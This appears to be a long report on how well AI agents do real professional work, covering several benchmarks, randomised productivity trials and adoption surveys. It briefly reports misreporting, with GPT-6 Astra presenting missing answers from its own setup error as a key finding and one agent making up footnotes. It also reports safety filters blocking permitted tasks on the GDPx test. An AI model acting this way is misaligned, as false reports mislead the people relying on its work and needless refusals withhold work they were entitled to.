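Suppose a client tries the AI first on a typical $200 project and discards the work if it fails. At a success rate of 16 percent, this saves money on average only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than $32 (16 percent of $200). At a success rate of 50 percent, the limit would be $100. A sixfold improvement in the score may have had so little visible effect on the economy partly because, at the success rates reached so far, handing over a whole project seldom saves money.

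#### Automated judges

Evaluating this work by hand is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It tuned the judge on work by four earlier agents until the judge's acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent, then used it to evaluate work by two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

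The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. It struggled because judging a design requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them as a client would, which is what AI agents are worst at. One project called for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. The picture should have come from the 3D model, which was crude and had no surface textures, as anyone who opened the file would have noticed. Scores from AI judges therefore deserve some suspicion, at least when assessing quality requires close inspection.

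The Center for AI Safety also found that models do no worse on projects that took the freelancer longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some long coding jobs in minutes. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for models, so forecasters can't simply apply it to freelance work.

### Epoch's own work

In February 2026, Ho tested AI on three tasks from his own job at Epoch AI. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, had to rebuild an interactive website for a complicated economic model. The site ran, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. Opus 4.5 had to write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, Ho would still rather have started again. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter,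 which takes Ho about two hours and is mostly copying and pasting. Two agents failed, and one made up the footnotes.

Epoch has since expanded this into the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders use a rubric that lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. In October, Hong and colleagues reported that the highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. If an employee had handed in any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the tasks, since the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones.

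One task was to plan and run a small pilot experiment on AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have noticed the problem and rerun the experiment. Because the code ran and the write-up included a result, someone reading only the summary could easily have believed the finding.

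In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and was given many examples of Epoch's style to learn from. It included so much information that the graphic communicated little, whereas Epoch's human designer produced a simple chart. Both failures involve judgment more than technique, and Hong and colleagues found the same across the set of tasks. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

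Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and four others in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. That same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both claims can be true of different work, but a firm deciding whether to rely on a model would do better to follow Epoch's example and test it on the firm's own tasks.

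The reports look more discouraging than they should because Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, after AI became good at it. Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score could stay near 65 percent for years while AI takes over more of the work. The sample is also small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation.

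### Why other tests give different scores

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer uses a supplied price list to prepare a quotation for a prospective client. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74 percent of these comparisons. A model as good as the professionals would win or tie at least half, so GPT-5.2 Pro was past parity on this test.

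Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 shorter tasks, averaging about two hours, from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Mercor deliberately included messy folders with duplicate files and material from unrelated projects. The best model scored 30 percent in February, and by September Sonnet 5.5 had reached 75.5 percent, according to Mercor. Mercor revised the test in between, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a 45-point rise.

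GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched on November 1, is one of the harder tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam, another broad test of AI agents, choose their fields badly because they go by share of GDP or an official list of occupations. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields where its designers expect the strongest models to be worth their price, such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12 percent at launch. By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 16.4 percent. Both would have scored higher if their safety filters had not blocked some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment.

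| Test | Work | What the percentage means | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many of them visual | Projects a client would accept | 15.8 (Fable 5, July) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work at a research group | Requirements met | 65 (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October) |
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Comparisons won or tied | 74 (GPT-5.2 Pro, February) |
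| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, corporate law | Score from an AI judge with a list of facts | 75.5 (Sonnet 5.5, September) |
| GDPx | Difficult tasks in high-value fields | Task score, with no partial credit in law and finance | 19.3 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |

These percentages measure different things, because Epoch gives credit for each requirement met, while the Remote Labor Index gives none for a nearly finished animation. The top scorers on Epoch's test would have scored zero if Epoch had used all-or-nothing grading.

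The form of the work affects the results as much as the grading does. GDPval and APEX-Agents mostly call for text, spreadsheets and documents, which suit language models. About 90 percent of the APEX-Agents tasks end in a written answer whose facts another AI can check. Many of the freelance projects produce visual or audio work, and small visible faults are enough to make a client refuse it. Fable 5's version of an engagement ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude.

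A low score on the Remote Labor Index is also better evidence of a gap between AI and ordinary professional work than a low score on GDPx. GDPx includes chip design, which is hard for most people too, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes tasks like re-creating a ring with a different stone, which is routine for a jewellery designer. There is a similar gap in office administration. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports tests in which an agent handles requests inside a small simulated company and is graded only on the state of the company's records afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on human resources tasks, at 43 percent.

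### Whether the gap will last

Jason Hausenloy, who helped create the Remote Labor Index, told The Washington Post (2026) in January that "the key question" was whether AI needs minor tweaks or fundamental breakthroughs to do real work. People who expect a lasting gap can point to the scores, which are still low. In November Anthropic announced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it had found with Claude, but the best models on sale that month still could not meet the standard for a research group's routine work. If general progress carried over easily to such work, these scores should have risen sooner.

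Ho adds that tasks easy for people are often hard for AI, and that nobody knows where the remaining weaknesses are until they run into them. He cites an estimate that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating programs, but notes that those horizons have been growing about as fast as the main ones. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

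The case for a closing gap depends on the rate of change. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded once for every 39 failures. By July it succeeded once for every 5.3 failures, so the odds of success had risen about 7.3-fold in eight months. If the odds keep multiplying at a steady rate, the score follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near 100 percent. The time from July 2026 to a given score is then

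months = 8 × ln(target odds / 0.188) / ln(7.3)

where 0.188 is the odds in July, and the target odds are 1 for a score of 50 percent and 9 for 90 percent. The lower rows of the table suppose that half or three-quarters of the measured progress came from better working conditions for the agents, and that those cannot improve much further.

| Odds rise 7.3-fold every | Score reaches 50% | Score reaches 90% |
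|---|---|---|
| 8 months, as measured | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 16 months | Late summer 2027 | Early 2029 |
| 32 months | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2031 |

Two dates are a thin basis for a curve, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways that the completed ones did not reveal. But even if progress were four times slower than measured, AI would still complete half of these projects before 2030. In February, before the strongest models of 2026 came out, Ho guessed that AI would have an even chance of mastering his three tasks by dates between late 2027 and early 2029. The rise in scores on APEX-Agents is consistent with these guesses. On present evidence, AI will probably be able to do most self-contained freelance projects by 2030, and it seems unlikely to lag behind people permanently on this kind of work. It is much less certain that AI will do these projects reliably enough for a client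 to stop checking, because that depends on the upper end of the curve, where progress is slow.

Such a result would not necessarily have large economic effects. AI passed parity with professionals on GDPval around the start of 2026, but Ho pointed out in February that AI's economic effects remained muted. Brand and Burnham expect something similar if models master all three of the tests they compare (GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index). They expect that people in the tested professions would spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results, much as programmers already do.

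### What the tests leave out

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. They left out physical work, jobs such as tutoring that involve talking to the client, and jobs such as project management that involve a team. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as making a website rank higher in searches. They accept that an AI could score 100 percent and still do worse than people at much of the work they left out.

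The remaining projects also involve no contact with a client. The freelancer who did the work supplied the brief after the client had settled on what they wanted, and the researchers checked that it contained everything necessary. In ordinary freelance work, a client may ask for a modern logo, reject three versions and then realize they want a traditional one. An agent in the test gets one set of instructions and submits one product, so it doesn't have to handle such changes.

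Employees have to keep track of more than freelancers do, such as which customer the firm must not annoy, what the director said about the budget last week and which colleague to ask. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, but defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick says this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve.

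An agent that fails a test doesn't harm anyone, either. As Ho watched an agent work on the newsletter, the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent an article with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho stepped in before anything was sent. A firm that lets an agent work unsupervised has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and for a floor plan or a tax return, that person will probably want to check the work even if the AI is usually right.

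Some of the omissions make AI look less useful than it is. The tests of complete projects count only what AI can do alone, but firms can save labour by having people and AI share the work long before AI can finish whole projects by itself. An AI attempt can also cost so little that a firm can pay someone to fix it and still save money. The Washington Post described a computer game that a freelancer had made for $1,485, while Anthropic's Sonnet model produced its attempt for less than $30. If a designer spends two hours repairing a draft by Fable 5 instead of eleven hours starting from nothing, the firm saves nine hours of work on a project that the Remote Labor Index would count as a failure.

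## Controlled experiments on people who work with AI

The nine hours that a designer might save by repairing an AI's draft are an assumption. To measure real savings, researchers have to compare people working with and without AI. A fair comparison is hard because the people who use AI most may already be unusually fast or motivated, and they choose tasks that suit AI.

### What random assignment adds

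In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a difference in results that is too large to be chance must come from access to AI. Surveys lack this comparison, so an employee who reports finishing twice as fast with AI is guessing how long the work would have taken without it.

A trial of single tasks can still mislead a firm. Suppose half of a sales team gets AI and wins 10 percent more orders than the other half. If it took some of those orders from the other half, the company gains less than the trial suggests. Programmers who write code faster may only lengthen the queue for review. A trial can also understate the gains, because a firm that gives AI to everyone can reorganise teams and take on new kinds of work, which few firms could do in a four-week trial. Effects on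 wages, prices and employment also depend on competitors and customers, who are outside the experiment.

### METR's trials of experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The participants were 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. Each programmer listed repairs and improvements that their project needed, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the programmer could use AI.

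The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When the programmers could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of the time. METR fixed the tasks before the coin toss, so nobody could seem more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into two.

The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

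Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They also lost more time on the tasks they knew best, probably because they already knew what to change while the AI had no access to the project's unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to programmers in general, and think AI could have helped a lot on new projects or unfamiliar code.

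METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial included 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The table also converts each estimate into a speed-up.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x |
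| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22x |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

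Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 80 percent on the other two. This cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20 percent. If the programmer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 5 percent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some programmers now ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could no longer say exactly how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models cause "material acceleration" and calls this kind of trial unreliable, but the February update calls the data very weak evidence for how much the speed-up had grown. AI probably sped these programmers up by late 2025, but the trial can't establish by how much.

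This problem gets worse as AI improves, since the people who gain most from it become the least willing to give it up. One way around it is to give everyone AI and vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, though on a single task with an easily measured result. The pilot doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

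### Felt and measured speed-ups

Anthropic's technical staff gave a much higher figure in April 2026, estimating that they were about 4x as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic reported this in its technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model then closed to the public, and forecasters have since used the figure to predict when AI will automate programming. The figure is a geometric mean, so answers of 2x and 8x would average 4x, and Anthropic says the answers varied widely. METR describes the survey as a poll of 130 people on the company's chat system.

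A 4x speed-up saves 75 percent of the time a task takes, compared with 18 percent in the more favourable of METR's two estimates. Better technology accounts for part of the difference, because METR's programmers used the tools of 2025 and Anthropic's staff had one of the strongest models in existence. The two groups also did different work. METR's volunteers maintained old, complicated code that they knew very well.

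People also misjudge their own speed. Participants in METR's first trial thought AI made them 1.25x as fast, when they actually worked at 0.84x their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their estimated 4x speed-up would be 2.7x. No one knows whether the error stays the same as models improve, but an error of that size would not explain the whole gap.

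The rest probably depends on what people mean by a speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates two meanings. An employee may mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The much stronger claim is that AI helps the company as much as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic didn't publish the question, so outsiders can't tell which meaning its staff had in mind. The critique's guess for the stronger sense is about 1.55x.

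AI can speed up people's work more than it increases the work's value, because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. A researcher might have AI build an interactive chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about speed and value between February and April. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased by 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

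Records of actual work have the same weakness. METR (2026) also had a language model read 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which the researcher treats as an upper limit. METR checked one employee's work more closely and found that nearly half of the estimated time was for work the employee would not have done without AI. Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 engineers who build OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent. On 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they completed work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours unaided, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch also calls its estimate of the time savings an upper bound.

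METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues for a higher figure. Anthropic's contributors were adding 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, which implies in all of Kwa's economic models that researchers are more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree. The argument depends on today's code being as good as the old code and no wordier, which is doubtful. In the first METR trial, programmers wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but took longer to finish.

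Most of this evidence is consistent with speed-ups of roughly 1.5x to 2x for heavy users in spring 2026, though the newest models may have raised that since. Anthropic put the effect on its overall research progress below 2x, rather than at 4x, partly because testing promising ideas still takes a lot of computing power. It had also followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind.

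### How a task gain shrinks to a job gain

Take an analyst who works 40 hours a week and spends 12 of them, or 30 percent, writing reports. AI halves the writing time to 6 hours. The analyst saves 6 hours out of 40, or 15 percent of the week. If checking the AI's drafts takes another 2 hours, the saving falls to 4 hours, or 10 percent. In general,

share of the week saved = *s* × (1 − 1/*k*) − *c*

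where *s* is the share of the week that the tasks used to fill, *k* is the speed-up on them and *c* is the share of the week now spent checking. The table leaves out checking.

| Share of the week AI helps with | Tasks 2x as fast | Tasks 4x as fast | Tasks take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 30% |
| 60% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 90% | 45% | 67.5% | 90% |

Speeding up a whole job 4x means cutting the time it takes by 75 percent. Even if AI did its tasks instantly, it would have to do the work that used to fill three-quarters of the week. That is believable for someone who used to write code all day, but much less so for someone who spends half the week in meetings.

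People may also change how they divide their time. In an example from METR's study of its own staff, a researcher now spends 4 hours a day coding with AI at 4x speed and 4 hours in meetings. Without AI, the same output would have taken 20 hours (16 of coding and 4 of meetings) instead of 8, so the speed-up is 2.5x. But someone who coded for 4 hours a day before AI and needs no more code now finishes it in one hour, which cuts the day from 8 hours to 5, a speed-up of 1.6x. The 2.5x figure is right only if the extra code is worth as much as the code the researcher would have written anyway.

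Saved time also does not automatically become output. The analyst's firm produces more only if the analyst has something useful to do with the spare 4 hours, and it cuts costs only if it can pay for fewer hours of work.

### Trials in workplaces

Early experiments found large speed gains on simple tasks. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, were 56 percent faster. This is a standard exercise, and the model's training data probably included many examples of it. Later studies of programmers' ordinary work found 14 to 51 percent more output, but they measured output by lines of code or number of changes, which AI can increase without helping programmers get more done.

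Outside programming, an early trial found that ChatGPT helped people write faster and better, and that weaker writers gained most. A study of technical support found that an AI assistant helped staff solve more problems per hour, again with most of the gain among the less skilled. A study of consultants found that performance could fall when they used AI on tasks beyond its abilities.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave 2,895 customer service agents an AI assistant and left another 3,045 without it. All had been in the job less than a year and dealt with refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by text chat. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the agent could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

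Access to the AI assistant cut the time customer service agents took to identify the problem by 7.9 percent, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1 percent. Identifying the problem took 36 seconds of an average chat of nearly eight minutes, so even doing it instantly would have shortened the chat by less than 8 percent. Agents may also have to contact a seller or get approval for a refund, and these steps take as long as before. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they came back with the same problem within three days just as often.

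On an average day, agents used the assistant's suggestions in only 29 percent of their chats, and 18 percent of agents never used it. Ni and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect of using a suggestion in every chat, and get 27.6 percent for identifying the problem and 4.1 percent for the whole chat. Agents with poorer ratings used the assistant more, so a direct comparison of users with non-users would be biased. Ni and colleagues use the random assignment of access to correct for this.

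The best agents also did worse with AI, which the average does not show. Among the fifth with the highest ratings before the trial, ratings fell and more customers had to come back. Agents handled nearly three chats at a time, and the top performers spent longer away from each customer when they used AI, which may have interrupted the conversation. For a firm, this could offset some of the gain from helping weaker staff. However, the assistant ran on models from 2023. Alibaba also gave it to everyone the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group for measuring longer-term effects.

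A more recent experiment suggests that the larger gains for weaker performers extend beyond single firms, where staff tend to have similar backgrounds. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online, some with AI and some without. AI helped everyone, but it helped people with less education considerably more. Education still affected how well people worked in a later part without AI, so the tool had not removed the gap in skills.

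### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial of AI in X-ray screening for breast cancer measured both patients' outcomes and how staff worked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, a specialised AI system rated each woman's risk, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

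An interim analysis found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload in mammography screening by 44 percent, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). In the main results, published in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

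These percentages are based on all cancers found at screening or in the following two years. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening and 82 appeared later, compared with 262 and 93 without AI. The cancers that appear later, called interval cancers, matter most because they are often aggressive. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was only 11 women and could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

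Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it narrowly passed. The result is good evidence that a hospital can save much of its reading time without missing more of the dangerous cancers, but weaker evidence that women will be healthier. AI helped find 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, so many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing. Finding those early may save lives later, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused harm.

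The trial took nearly five years from the first screening to the main results, and it tested one AI system with one type of X-ray machine in one country. The 44 percent saving applies only to reading screening images. If that work fills a quarter of a radiologist's week, the saving is 11 percent of the week.

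## How many people and firms use AI, and how much they spend

Savings like those in the Swedish trial matter to a whole economy only if many people use AI for much of their work. Published adoption rates range from a quarter of American firms to almost nine in ten organisations worldwide, so people on every side of the argument about 2030 can cite one that supports their view.

### Why the adoption rates disagree

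Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the period ending November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent said they had, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rise has sped up, from 2.2 points between mid-November and early May to 5.1 points from early May to early October. If the rate kept rising by about 8 points a year, as it did over the past year, nearly 60 percent of firms would be using AI at the end of 2030.

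The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. The Census Bureau first asked about AI in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the rate jumped to about 18 percent. A bakery that uses AI only to write its advertisements could correctly have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. In October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The rate barely changed, perhaps because the new question also gives the old name.

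Household surveys give higher figures. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 62 percent used generative AI for some purpose, and 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs.

Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, counts a business as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. By this measure, 56.8 percent of Ramp's customers had adopted AI in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes the September figure as more than half of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's customers. The measure also misses businesses that use only free tools, and it counts businesses that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

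Executives report the highest rates. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function.

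| Who and what | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Kent Applied, November 2026 |
| US workers who use it for their jobs | 45% | Bick and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | 57% | Kharazian, October 2026 |
| US adults under 65 who use it for anything | 62% | Bick and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 |
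| Organisations worldwide, according to respondents | Nearly 90% | Benaich, May–June 2026 |

Several of these figures could be right at once. Imagine an economy with 90 firms of 5 people and 10 firms of 200. If 20 percent of the small firms and 60 percent of the large ones use AI, 24 percent of all firms do. The firms that use AI employ 53 percent of all workers. If half of their staff use it, 26 percent of all workers do.

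American data have the same pattern. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Firm size can't explain all the differences between surveys, though. At about the same time, a survey of executives suggested that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms using AI, and 41 percent of workers said they used it for work, according to a Federal Reserve comparison reported by TechInformed. The comparison also points to differences in what counts as use and in what respondents know. Since 41 percent of workers used AI but only 32 percent worked at firms that reported using it to the Census Bureau, many employees must be using it in ways that whoever fills in the form doesn't know about or doesn't count.

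### From trying AI to rebuilding work around it

Many surveys count people as AI users if they used a chatbot even once in the past month. Asking about the past week is stricter. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of American workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of all working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2 percent of all working hours.

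If users work average hours, they use AI for about 16 percent of their time, or 6.4 hours in a 40-hour week, and save a little over two hours. The share was 14.5 percent in 2024, so most of the growth in AI use came from new users rather than heavier use. Other surveys find less use. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports a study by Gallup and two non-profits which found that 28 percent of employees use AI weekly. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

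Frequent use of AI may be growing faster outside work than at work. The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8 percent in March to 19 percent in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*.

AI use varies widely by occupation. Bick and colleagues find that 79 percent of software developers use generative AI at work, compared with 8 percent of receptionists and 5 percent of animal caretakers. Researchers who predict AI's effects from lists of tasks usually expect clerical staff to use it a lot, but rules on private data or a lack of technical skill may hold receptionists back. Use also varies among people with the same job. In two-fifths of occupations, between 20 and 50 percent of workers use AI, and no single task has a rate of AI use above 70 percent.

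These gaps might close by themselves. Bick and colleagues also find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, perhaps because people learn it for one obvious purpose and then try it for others. Another possible explanation is that enthusiasts start earlier and use AI for more tasks.

Far fewer organisations have rebuilt work around AI, the last of the four stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's account. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026) reports that 21 percent of the AI adopters McKinsey surveyed have redesigned whole workflows. Frequent users told Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). Both surveys fit Carollo and colleagues' judgment that adoption is rapid but mostly light.

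### What people hand over to AI

Anthropic classifies samples of conversations with Claude for the Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use the model. In the June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) found that about 35 percent of weekday conversations in its chat and office products were personal, compared with just under half at weekends. The conversations most often produced explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent).

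Anthropic counts a conversation as automation when the user asks its model, Claude, to complete a task and adds little or nothing. Companies can connect their own software to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic says 77 percent of business use through the interface was automation in September 2025, compared with about 50 percent of use on its website. Coding has since continued to move from the website to the interface.

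The product people use affects how much they delegate to AI, even for the same work. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but only one instruction in Claude Code. People gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code even when the model was the same. Better products could therefore increase automation even if the models don't improve.

Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30 percent of Claude's use but only 4 percent of American jobs. In the September 2025 data, coding made up over half of use in India but about a third worldwide. People in low-adoption countries were more likely to hand whole tasks to Claude, while people in high-adoption countries were more likely to work through tasks with it, even after Anthropic controlled for the kinds of task. How often people hand over whole tasks is therefore a poor measure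 of how far a country has adopted AI.

A serious weakness of logs is that the company usually doesn't know the user's job. Bick and colleagues point out that OpenAI's researchers classed more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, a task that official job descriptions list for occupations with only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer who asks for help with a contract is drafting a legal document, but the conversation looks like editing. Logs also leave out people who never use AI.

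AI can automate a task while people still supervise it. Agents that worked around the clock would do 14.3 percent of their work on Sundays. In Ramp's data, Sunday's share of tokens (the small pieces of text AI companies count to measure use) fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments (Stevens, 2026, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*).

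The title is slightly overstated. If employees used no AI on Sundays, round-the-clock agents could still account for up to 44 percent of tokens (6.3 divided by 14.3). Employees work some Sundays, so the true share must be lower. Agents that answer customers' messages by themselves may also be busiest on weekdays, if that is when most customers write. The data are good evidence against the idea that most business AI now runs day and night, but they don't measure how much people supervise it on weekdays.

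### Revenue as a measure of use

Revenue is less vague than survey answers because it shows what customers paid. Anthropic's sales were $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's were about $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At that rate, annual sales would be $68 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI, or about $108 billion together.

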